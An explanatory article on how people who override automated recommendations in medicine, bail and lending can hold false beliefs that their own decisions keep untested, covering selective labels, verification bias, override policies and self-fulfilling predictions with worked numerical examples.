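# Self-confirming feedback when people override automated decisions

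## What an override is and how it can confirm itself

Software now recommends decisions about loans, bail and medical treatment, and in many of these settings a person can overrule the recommendation. The person is there to catch the software's mistakes. To do that well, they need to know how often the software is right, and how often they are right when they disagree with it. They learn this, if at all, from how past cases turned out. But their own decisions partly determine which outcomes anyone can see, so they can hold a false belief about the software for years without seeing a result that contradicts it.

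A doctor supervises a system that recommends, for each patient, whether to do a biopsy. She learns whether the system was right only if she does the biopsy, because a pathologist then examines the tissue. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) built a mathematical model around this case in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. Their business school, ESMT Berlin, explains that the setting alone can keep the doctor from learning whether the machine is better, though people who keep overruling algorithms are often thought to mistrust machines by temperament.

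### The steps and their names

The software is an automated decision system, which makes or recommends a decision about a case. The doctor is the overseer, the person who sees the recommendation and can accept or overrule it. An override is a final decision by the overseer that differs from the recommendation. An agreed case is one in which the final decision matches the recommendation, whatever the overseer's reasoning. If a doctor ignores the screen and happens to order the biopsy the software recommended, it is still an agreed case.

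Overriding is only one part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, with interventions that range from correcting a single output to retraining the whole system. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) makes the power to overrule single outputs a legal requirement: overseers of high-risk systems must be able, among other things, to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The human oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

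Suppose the system recommends a biopsy for a patient. The doctor weighs that recommendation against what she sees on the scan, and decides. The outcome may be a pathology result or just a patient who goes home. Recording the outcome is a separate step, because a result may never reach her. If another hospital finds the tumour two years later, her own files may show nothing. She uses the record to revise her beliefs about the system and her own reading of scans, and she brings those revised beliefs to the next patient.

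Each decision also has a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if she had decided otherwise. If she sends the patient home, the counterfactual outcome is the result the biopsy would have given. Whether there is a tumour doesn't depend on her decision, which affects only what she learns. A bank that refuses a loan has a harder problem, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay it.

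The doctor's individual decisions form an override policy, which is the rule or habit that determines which cases an overseer reviews, who may override, in which direction, and what an override requires. A hospital might let any doctor cancel a recommended biopsy but require a second signature to add one. A policy can also be unwritten, such as a doctor's habit of approving every recommendation on a busy afternoon. The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that overseers overrule. It is easy to calculate but does not show whether the overrides were right.

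Only patients who had a biopsy have a pathology result, so the hospital's data have selective labels, meaning they contain the outcome only for cases that received a certain decision. Judging the system's accuracy from those cases alone risks verification bias, the error that arises when the decision determines which patients have their true condition checked.

### When oversight confirms itself

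Oversight is self-confirming when a false belief about the machine or the overseer leads to overrides whose recorded results never contradict that belief. This requires that the overseer use the belief to decide when to override, that the overrides determine which outcomes the overseer observes, and that those outcomes fit the false belief as well as they fit the true one.

Suppose the system recommends 200 biopsies a year. On 100 of these scans the doctor also sees something suspicious, so she orders the biopsy, and 40 of the patients have cancer. On the other 100 she sees nothing suspicious. She believes the system is reacting to harmless shadows and that perhaps 1 in 100 of these patients has cancer. She would order a biopsy at any risk above 1 in 20, so she overrides all 100 recommendations. In fact, 15 of these patients have cancer.

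Each year she receives 100 pathology results, and 40 are positive. Her own theory leads her to expect about 40. So would a correct theory, because the two differ only about the patients she sent home. Bayes' rule, the formula for how evidence should change a belief, gives:

odds on the true belief after the results = odds before × (probability of the results if the true belief holds ÷ probability of the results if the false belief holds)

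The fraction in brackets equals 1, so the odds do not change. After ten years she has 1,000 pathology results and the same opinion she started with, and she has sent home 150 patients with cancer whom the system had flagged. She has made no error of reasoning. But she is wrong about herself as well as the system, because believing that the flags she overrides are false alarms means believing that she misses almost no cancers.

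Real clinics partly break these assumptions. Some of the 150 will come back with symptoms, and if someone links them to the earlier scan, the contrary evidence arrives late. The doctor in the example also judges the system on the disputed scans without considering its record on the agreed ones. She could instead reason that a system with a good record on the agreed scans is probably good on the disputed ones, and then the biopsies she did order would give her some evidence about those she refused. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model does carry what she learns from one case to the next, but she may still never settle whether the machine is better. The strict form of the trap, in which the evidence has no bearing on the false belief, is therefore a limiting case. Weaker forms, in which the doctor gets a little relevant evidence, are probably more common.

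### The idea in game theory

Economists worked out this logic long before anyone applied it to software. In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. The best-known kind is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given what the others would really do, including in situations that never come up. This is a strong requirement because players can't learn about those situations by playing. Friedrich Hayek had already observed in 1937 that people's plans may be stable only because they have no chance of learning the facts that would change them. In 1973, Frank Hahn used a similar idea to define equilibrium as a state in which the messages an economy generates give people no reason to change their theories or policies.

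Pierpaolo Battigalli described this in game-theoretic terms in his undergraduate thesis at Bocconi University in 1987, under the name "conjectural equilibrium". His later English commentary, Battigalli (2012), in *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, includes an example in which two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives the first player a payoff of 2 and the second a payoff of 1, whatever the other does. The risky action gives them 3 and 2 respectively if the other plays safe, and 0 if the other also takes the risk. Each believes that the other is taking the risk, so both play safe. Both are wrong, and either would gain by switching. But the safe action gives the same payoff whatever the other does, so if the players see only their own payoffs, neither learns that their belief is wrong.

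Levine and Fudenberg (1993) arrived at the idea independently in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* and gave it its usual name. In their definition, each player makes the best reply to what they believe, and those beliefs have to be correct only about what happens in play. A player can be wrong about everything else indefinitely. Battigalli and three co-authors (2015) argue that this kind of uncertainty is pervasive even in games that people have played many times. They cite a proverb that people who take a new road "know what they leave but do not know what they will find".

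An overseer faces a one-person version of this situation, in which she has no opponent but has to guess the true condition of patients or borrowers. She never sees what would happen if she followed the recommendations she always rejects.

Whether she keeps avoiding that road depends mostly on whether she experiments. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) explains the concept's assumptions. Players learn normally from what they see, and evidence can change their prior beliefs, but they do very little just to gain information. Someone who cared enough about the future would occasionally try the alternative to see what happened. A doctor has a decent reason not to, because a biopsy she believes is pointless hurts the current patient, and what she learns from it would mainly help later ones. The doctor in the biopsy model likewise concentrates on the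 best choice for the current case because the stakes are high.

A few stray exceptions may not be enough, and they can even mislead. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries attract foreign investors by granting them monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses and loses all its investment to the other. An agency that studies these episodes concludes that refusing yields a welfare of zero, against an average of 3.3 for granting the monopoly. If both countries refused at once, the investors would stay and each country would get 4, but the data never include that case. An overseer who learns from occasional exceptions has a similar difficulty if they are unlike the cases she normally overrides. However, Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves for a broader version of self-confirming equilibrium that more informative feedback shrinks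 the set of behaviours that can persist in this way.

There is some laboratory evidence that the resulting losses are large. Fudenberg and Levine separate the losses that players knowingly accept from the losses they could discover only by trying something else. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly took by rejecting ungenerous offers. These figures do not carry over directly to radiologists or loan officers, who see far more cases than the ten or so rounds subjects typically play. But seeing more cases does little to prevent such losses if the outcomes that matter stay hidden.

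### Errors that look similar

Confirmation bias is the problem most easily mistaken for self-confirming oversight. A person with confirmation bias receives contrary evidence and misreads it. For example, a doctor judges a scan harmless, and when the biopsy comes back positive, she blames a mix-up at the laboratory. The doctor with the 150 missed cancers never received contrary evidence, because nobody took the samples. She would change her mind if she saw positive results, so training in how to weigh evidence, which might help against confirmation bias, would not help her. Confirmation bias is also a problem for oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that is usually but not always right, and concludes that helping them meaningfully is far from simple.

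A self-fulfilling prediction leads to actions that make it come true. For example, a system predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. A self-defeating prediction leads to actions that stop it from coming true, as when a warning of infection prompts doctors to give antibiotics that prevent it. In the biopsy case, by contrast, the doctor's belief stays false, because mistaking a tumour for a shadow does not make the tumour go away. A self-fulfilling prediction can also occur together with the problem in the biopsy case, as when doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a poor forecast and so stop seeing how such patients would have done with treatment.

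Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. A loan clerk shows it when he confirms every refusal without opening the file, and he might well continue even if he received complete repayment data every month. His problem is attention. The AI Act treats it partly as a problem of awareness, so it requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes. Uncritical agreement can also become self-confirming. If the clerk never overrules a refusal, the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and his trust in the system is never tested.

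Many false beliefs about a machine correct themselves, because acting on them produces the evidence against them. Suppose that the doctor wrongly thinks the system misses cancers, and she orders biopsies for patients it had cleared. The samples keep coming back benign, and after some months she stops. Fudenberg and Levine describe the same process in economic policy. A ruler who taxes heavily only in wartime sees that high taxes bring in four units of revenue and low taxes one, and decides to tax heavily all the time. The peasants stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake. If the ruler had wrongly believed that a good policy would fail, the ruler would not have tried it and so would not have discovered the mistake. Testing a false belief can still do harm, as it does to the patients who have needless biopsies. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that a mistake that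 gets tried can do more harm than a self-confirming one when decision makers are sufficiently far-sighted, since they would experiment their way out of a self-confirming error anyway.

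## Which outcomes an override policy hides

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will return for trial, but the court finds out only if she releases him, since a jailed defendant has no chance to stay away. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to explain selective labels. The defendants with a known outcome are the ones a judge chose to release, so they are not a random sample of everyone who came before the court. The paper proposes a technique called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers to test whether software predicts better than judges do. The missing outcomes are just as much of a problem for a judge who wants to know when to overrule the software.

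*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) distinguishes the probability a judge wants to know from the one that such data give. Let X be the recorded facts about a case, Y the outcome, and D = 1 the decision that reveals the outcome. The judge wants to know P(Y | X), the probability that a defendant with this file will fail to return. The data give P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability that such a defendant will fail to return if a judge has already thought him safe enough to release. These probabilities can differ greatly when judges notice things that the file leaves out. Suppose two defendants have the same file, but one has his family in the courtroom, and the judge releases only him. If he returns, that lowers the estimated risk for everyone with that file, including the man she detained.

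### The action that reveals the outcome

Whether an override hides an outcome depends on the final action. Releasing a defendant, making a loan, taking a biopsy and giving a drug all produce something to observe, while detaining the defendant, refusing the loan, sending the patient home and cancelling the drug order mostly do not. An override therefore hides the outcome when it replaces an action that would have produced something to observe with one that does not, and it reveals an outcome that would have stayed hidden when it does the opposite.

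| Setting | Agreed case, outcome visible | Agreed case, outcome hidden | Override that reveals the outcome | Override that hides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Both favour release: the court sees whether the defendant returns | Both favour detention | Machine recommends detention, judge releases | Machine recommends release, judge detains |
| Loans | Both favour lending: the lender sees whether the borrower repays | Both favour refusal | Machine refuses, reviewer lends | Machine approves, reviewer refuses |
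| Biopsies | Both favour a biopsy: the pathologist finds cancer or doesn't | Neither favours a biopsy; a missed cancer may surface later | Machine clears the patient, doctor orders a biopsy | Machine recommends a biopsy, doctor sends the patient home |
| Drug-safety alerts | No alert, doctor prescribes: harm can come to light | Alert, doctor cancels the order: nobody learns whether the drug would have done harm | Alert, doctor prescribes anyway: harm can come to light | No alert, doctor decides against the drug; the alert log shows nothing |

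FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* defines a high-side override as a lender declining an applicant who scored above the cutoff. In a low-side override, the lender accepts an applicant who scored below it. So the lender has repayment data on its low-side overrides but not on its high-side ones.

Drug alerts look like the exception in the table because the software displays a message only when it detects a possible problem. A doctor enters a prescription, a warning appears that the drug may interact with another, and she either cancels the order or dismisses the warning. Every override therefore lets the drug through, and if the patient is harmed, someone may notice. If she cancels the order, the patient doesn't get the drug, and nobody learns whether the warning was necessary.

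Research on these alerts has the same slant. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed charts to judge whether each override was reasonable, and only five studies examined harm to patients. The available figures on harm are 16.5 events per 100 overrides judged inappropriate and 2.74 per 100 judged appropriate. No matching figure could exist for accepted alerts, because those patients never took the drug. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, covers 24,849 interaction alerts, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers then examined 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate. They did not include accepted alerts in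 this sample, though some of those patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

This affects which false beliefs can last. If a doctor wrongly thinks the alerts are noise and keeps dismissing them, some of her patients will have reactions that could change her mind. A doctor who wrongly trusts the alerts can cancel orders for years without seeing any evidence that the drugs were safe. The reverse is true of biopsies, as it was for the doctor who missed 150 cancers. It helps to work out which of these mistakes would show up in the outcomes before asking whether an overseer trusts a machine too much or too little.

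### A thousand loan applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The machine approves 600 and refuses 400. Reviewers read every file and reverse 100 of the approvals and 50 of the refusals. The lender makes 550 loans, 500 that both the machine and the reviewers approved and 50 that only the reviewers approved. Later, 30 of the 500 borrowers and 3 of the 50 default, which is 6% of each group. The lender has no repayment data on the other 450 applicants, 350 whom both refused and 100 whom only the reviewers refused.

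Perhaps 5 of those 100 applicants would have defaulted, or perhaps 40. The lender's records would be identical in either case, with the same applications, scores, 150 overrides and 33 defaults. A better analysis of the records would not help, because the number of defaults among those 100 was never recorded.

Yet the difference matters to the lender. Suppose a repaid loan earns it $100 and a default loses it $900, so that lending is profitable when fewer than 1 in 10 borrowers default. If the 100 would have defaulted at 5%, refusing them cost the lender $5,000 in lost profit. If they would have defaulted at 40%, refusing them saved it $30,000. The 50 rescued loans earned $2,000, and they are the only part of the reviewers' work for which the lender has results. The reviewers may well have good judgement, as those 50 loans suggest, but the loans are evidence only about when to overturn a refusal,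 and most of the reviewers' overrides turned approvals into refusals.

The override rate also doesn't show whether the reviewers are saving the lender money or losing it, because here it is 15% in both cases. Frequent overrides do suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process*.

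D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that made very small loans. He could check the machine against real repayments where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans were never made. He calls the cases that the machine would accept and the humans refused the "ambiguous set", and explains how to put limits on what it could contain. In the example, the reviewers' overrides lost $8,000 overall in the worst case, where all 100 ambiguous applicants would have repaid, and gained $92,000 in the best case, where all would have defaulted. The gap between these limits is the number of ambiguous cases times the combined cost of the two possible errors, or 100 × ($900 + $100) = $100,000. Because the range includes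 both a small loss and a large gain, it is not much use for deciding whether to keep the reviewers, but the data don't support a narrower one without further assumptions.

This comparison excludes the 350 applicants refused by both the machine and the reviewers, because the lender would have turned them away with or without reviewers. Their outcomes would still be needed to measure the machine's absolute performance. With 450 outcomes missing, the default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 3.3% to 48.3%.

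Real lenders rarely find out how misleading their accepted cases are, because they would have to lend to people they expect to default. Monedo, an online lender, did this in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares 39,579 loans that Monedo granted in the usual way with 1,967 that it granted at random. In the first group 39% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, and in the random group 66% did. Selection probably doesn't explain that gap as simply as it appears to. The data also include 18,047 refused applications, and even if all those applicants had failed to pay, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The paper puts Monedo's past acceptance rates at 20% to 40%, so the data most likely include only some of the refusals. Still, a lender that assumed a 39% rate for all applicants would have been badly wrong.

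Credit reports can sometimes partly fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, tracks people's credit reports after a refusal and uses their defaults on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit lines as a stand-in for the missing outcome. Refused applicants defaulted more often on those products. This evidence is useful where it exists, but someone who keeps up with a credit card might not have kept up with a larger loan on top of it.

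### The same applications under other policies

The 450 outcomes are missing partly because of the reviewers' opinions and partly because of the rules on what reviewers may do with those opinions. The table compares override policies while holding the 1,000 files and the reviewers' views of them fixed. The first three rows follow from the example. The last two need extra assumptions, which are explained below.

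| Override policy | Outcomes seen | From the machine's 600 approvals | From the machine's 400 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either direction | 550 | 500 | 50 |
| Only towards refusal | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Only towards approval | 650 | 600 | 50 |
| Review of uncertain cases only | 580 | 540 | 40 |
| Supervisor's consent needed | 540 | 520 | 20 |

Suppose reviewers may overturn the machine's approvals but not its refusals. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) mentions a similar rule for the ratings that banks give to borrowers, under which experts may only downgrade the machine's proposal. In the loan example, the lender then sees 500 outcomes, none from applicants the machine refused, so it cannot discover that the machine is too strict. It also learns nothing about its reviewers' overrides, because every override ends in a refusal. The reviewers see defaults on loans they let through,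 and each one looks like a reason to refuse more people, but they never find out which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. I expect reviewers under this rule to become stricter over the years, whether or not they should.

If reviewers may override the machine only to approve applicants, the lender sees how all 600 of the machine's approvals turn out. This settles the question the original records left open, because the 600 loans will include 35 defaults if the disputed applicants default at 5% and 70 if they default at 40%. To learn about the reviewers as well, the lender needs them to record which 100 applicants they would have refused, because otherwise it can't tell the disputed loans from the agreed ones. The lender has to make the disputed loans to learn this, and it loses $30,000 on them if they default at 40%. The machine's refusals also stay mostly untested. The 50 refused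 applicants whom reviewers approve are the ones they liked best, so their outcomes are weak evidence about the other 350.

Many organisations can't afford to pay people to read every file, so they send reviewers only the uncertain ones. Suppose the reviewers see the 300 applications closest to the machine's cutoff, 180 of them approvals and 120 refusals, and that this band contains 60 of their original refusals and 40 of their original rescues. The lender now sees every outcome from the machine's 420 confident approvals, so it can test them fairly, but it sees none from the 280 confident refusals. If the machine is confidently wrong about some group of applicants, the lender will discover wrong approvals through defaults but won't discover wrong refusals, because no reviewer sees those applications and no loan is made. The lender also sees the reviewers' judgment only on close calls, so it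 can't tell whether they would have caught the machine's worst mistakes.

Some systems go further and withhold their recommendation on difficult cases, so people have nothing to override and the records contain no disagreements to learn from. Withholding also seems to change what people decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment on clinical decisions in which this design partly protected clinicians from the effects of inaccurate predictions. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors, meaning they missed more conditions that were present. Where a missed condition also means that nobody orders a test, these extra errors would fall among the cases with no recorded outcome.

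When overrides need a supervisor's consent, only some of the reviewers' decisions take effect. Suppose the supervisor approves 80 of the 100 refusals and 20 of the 50 rescues that reviewers propose. The 20 applicants she accepts despite the reviewers' objections get loans, and their repayments are direct evidence of whether those objections were sound. But she accepted them because the objections seemed weak, so they can't stand in for the other 80. If asking for consent is a nuisance, reviewers may also stop raising objections they expect to lose, and their disagreements are then recorded as agreement. Hospitals use smaller obstacles of the same kind. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital that required a password to override. A low override rate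 under such a rule may mean that the machine is good or that doctors are too busy to override it. A lender or hospital with a consent rule should therefore record the overrides people propose as well as the ones that go through.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers were correcting for this problem long before the term "selective labels" existed. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, that establishes the patient's true condition. Doctors are reluctant to biopsy people whose test was normal, so accuracy figures based only on biopsied patients suffer from verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review in which 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 had unrecognized verification bias, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

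Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 people scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cases of cancer. It is normal for the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find 5 cases. Among the people with biopsies, the scan flagged 50 of the 55 with cancer, so its sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) appears to be 91%. It cleared 35 of the 60 without cancer, so its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) appears to be 58%.

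The usual correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of the 75 checked patients with abnormal scans had cancer, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans would. If 5 of the 40 checked patients with normal scans had cancer, then 50 of all 400 would. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, compared with 91% (50 of 55) among checked patients alone. It cleared 350 of 383 healthy people, a specificity of 91%.

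That corrected figure depends heavily on the five cancers found among people with normal scans. If the biopsies had found two, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 participants in which 10% had the reference test, and found the results about as imprecise as those of a study of 100 participants who all had it. A good screening programme will nearly always have this problem because it misses few cancers.

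The correction also assumes that only the scan result determined who had a biopsy. But a doctor overrode 40 normal scans, and she presumably had reasons, such as a lump that she could feel. If so, those 40 people were more likely to have cancer than the other 360. If the rate among the 360 was 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 8, the scan's true sensitivity is about 83%, and someone who treats the 40 as typical of everyone with a normal scan will think the machine is worse than it is. Waiting to see which of the other patients fall ill doesn't fully solve this, because it checks some people by biopsy and others by follow-up. When two standards give different answers, the error can go in either direction, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains.

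### Cases that every reviewer refuses

Scaling up is a simple form of reweighting. Each of the 40 people with a normal scan and a biopsy represented 10 people with normal scans. In general, the weight of an observed case is 1 divided by the probability of observing the outcome for a case with the same recorded facts. If reviewers lend to 1 in 5 applicants of a certain kind, each borrower counts five times. If they lend to 1 in 200, each borrower counts 200 times, and one default can greatly change the estimate. If they lend to none, there are no borrowers to weight.

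In statistics, the positivity condition requires this probability to be above zero for every kind of case. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the condition fails, the usual measures of a decision's average effect can become impossible to determine from the data. Suppose that 80 of the 350 applicants with two refusals are bankrupt, and that neither the machine nor any reviewer ever accepts a bankrupt applicant. Collecting a million more applications under the same policy would add thousands of bankrupt applicants but no repayment records for them. A model will still give them a score, but it has to extrapolate from people who aren't bankrupt.

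De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. People most consistently refuse the cases that look obviously bad to them, so those cases never produce an outcome. The law can also require refusal, as in New Hampshire, where a defendant under arrest for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of recovery after cardiac arrest, describes a similar problem in medicine. Doctors always withdraw life support from certain types of patient, so no one observes whether such a patient could have recovered.

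Software with a fixed cutoff violates the condition by design if no one overrides it, because everyone below the cutoff has zero chance of acceptance. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how bad the result can be with a deliberately extreme example. There are two types of applicant, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which can raise the score of one type only by lowering the score of the other. With complete data, the best setting scores both types equally. But the model accepts only the type that makes up 10% of applicants, so it is fitted only to their repayments, which pushes the setting as far as possible in their favour. This lowers the score of the other 90%. Few lenders use a model this crude, but the problem arises without any change in the applicants' behaviour or errors in the data.

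Human overrides can help here, since every applicant accepted from below the cutoff supplies an outcome. Differences between reviewers also help, because one lenient reviewer who sometimes accepts a type of applicant is enough to satisfy positivity for that type. But reweighting also requires the recorded facts to account for the decision, and overrides tend to violate this requirement. Kozodoi and colleagues describe a reviewer who turns down an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment over unpaid debts that the scoring model does not include. Among applicants with the same recorded facts, only those without a judgment get loans, so giving the borrowers more weight only repeats the results of people without judgments. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds on how well an algorithm would do when decision-makers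 see more than the records contain. For an exact answer, it needs to assume that the records account for the decision and that every kind of case has a real chance of an observed outcome.

One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to use experts' consistent decisions in their place, for example by assuming that an applicant whom every expert refuses would have defaulted. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, but acknowledge that experts may also agree because they share a false belief or a prejudice, and that the observed data alone can't show whether they do.

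## When the decision changes the outcome

An alert flags 100 hospital patients as likely to develop a serious infection. Doctors give all of them antibiotics, and 20 fall ill anyway. The hospital knows what happened to every patient, so its data don't have the gap left by the refused loan applicants, but it still can't tell whether the alert was any good.

Suppose it was a good alert. Without treatment 40 of the patients would have fallen ill, and the antibiotics halved that number. Or suppose it was useless, because it picked patients with the ward's ordinary risk of 20%, and the antibiotics did nothing for them. In both cases 20 patients fall ill. The hospital observes only one number, which depends on two things it doesn't know:

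recorded rate = untreated risk × (1 − share of illness that treatment prevents)

If 20% of treated patients become ill, their untreated risk could have been 40%, with the antibiotics preventing half the illness, or 20%, with the antibiotics preventing none. Treating 10,000 patients would measure the 20% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. Earlier evidence that the antibiotics halve the risk would settle the question, but only if it held for patients like these.

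Here the decision is one of the causes of the outcome, unlike in the biopsy example, where the tumour was there whatever the doctor decided. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses the term outcome performativity for settings in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. The paper points out that ordinary records can't reveal this effect, because whoever made the predictions based them on the patients' condition. If flagged patients do worse than others, the prediction may have harmed them or they may have been sicker to begin with. Assigning predictions at random would separate these explanations.

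As with drug-safety alerts, misplaced trust is the mistake that can last. A doctor who trusts the useless alert treats everyone it flags, sees 20 fall ill, and believes the antibiotics prevented illness in another 20.

### Patients whose alerts doctors overrode

Doctors rarely ignore every alert, and the patients they leave untreated look like a comparison group for those they treat. Suppose the alert flags another 50 patients and doctors override it for all of them. Five (10%) fall ill, compared with 20% of the treated patients, so the antibiotics seem to double the risk.

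But the doctors had reasons for not treating these 50 patients. Perhaps the 50 were sitting up and talking, while the other 100 were feverish and confused. The 10% is the untreated risk of patients who looked well, and it would be the same whether the untreated risk of the other 100 was 20% or 40%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes the general dilemma. An evaluation that includes all patients has outcome bias, because treatment altered some of the results, while one restricted to untreated patients can have selection bias.

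Such a comparison can be very misleading. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a New Zealand cardiovascular model. For a hypothetical woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model predicted a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for medication lowered the predicted risk to 8%. The likely reason is that people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure that the model didn't include. It would be dangerous for a doctor to read the difference as the effect of stopping the medication.

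Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) prove in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that monitoring untreated patients can still detect change if the selection bias stays constant over time. For example, illness among untreated patients with a given score might rise from 10% to 15%. If doctors have selected these patients in the same way throughout, both figures are biased by the same amount, so the risk without treatment for everyone with that score has also risen by five percentage points.

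That condition is hard to meet when doctors are learning about the alert. Feng and colleagues cite research on a sepsis warning system showing that how likely clinicians were to respond to it depended on their earlier experience with it. A doctor who loses faith in an alert starts to override it for sicker patients too, so more of her untreated patients fall ill even if the alert works as well as before.

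### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

A prediction can cause or prevent the outcome it predicts, depending on how people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two examples. In the first, a lender charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, which can cause the predicted default. In the second, a hospital predicts which patients will return after discharge and intervenes to keep them well.

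Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high risk of a heart attack, and this extra help tends to prevent the predicted outcome. In a pandemic, however, they may reserve ventilators for the patients most likely to survive. Withholding help from patients with poor prospects tends to make the forecast come true.

When a model harms patients, its measured accuracy can improve, so routine monitoring can miss the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple setting. A patient either gets a treatment or doesn't, and an outcome Y either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). The model uses one feature, X, which has two values, such as a slow-growing or a fast-growing tumour. Before they have the model, doctors ignore X and treat everyone or no one. The hospital then fits the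 model to its old records, and doctors treat only patients whose predicted probability of Y = 1 is above a threshold. They therefore treat one group and not the other.

The proof concerns discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with Y = 1 has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient with Y = 0, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

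Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call it harmful if using it gives some group a worse expected outcome than the old policy did. Their definition of "self-fulfilling" is broader than the usual one, since it includes models that change nothing and some that help patients.

### More deaths and a better AUC

Their main example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it, so the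 centre now treats only patients who don't benefit.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. Under the old policy, patients with slow-growing tumours make up 60 of the 100 survivors, and those with fast-growing tumours make up 60 of the 100 deaths. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC are all 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with slow-growing tumours make up 60 of the 80 survivors, and those with fast-growing tumours make up 80 of the 120 deaths. The AUC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more people die.

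Proposition 5 in the paper explains the rise. The model is self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the probability of Y = 1 in either group, and it isn't if treatment lowers that probability in both. The proposition excludes groups in which the outcome is certain. The policy always treats the group with the higher predicted probability. If nobody was treated before, a treatment that raises the probability of Y = 1 raises it in that group. If everybody was treated before, withdrawing such a treatment lowers the probability in the other group. Either change widens the gap between the groups, which makes patients easier to rank.

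By Proposition 7, if Y = 1 is a good outcome such as survival, a model harms a group in exactly two cases: doctors stop giving the group a treatment that helped, or start giving it one that hurts. The model's accuracy on the old records appears in neither proposition, so a high AUC before deployment does not rule out harm.

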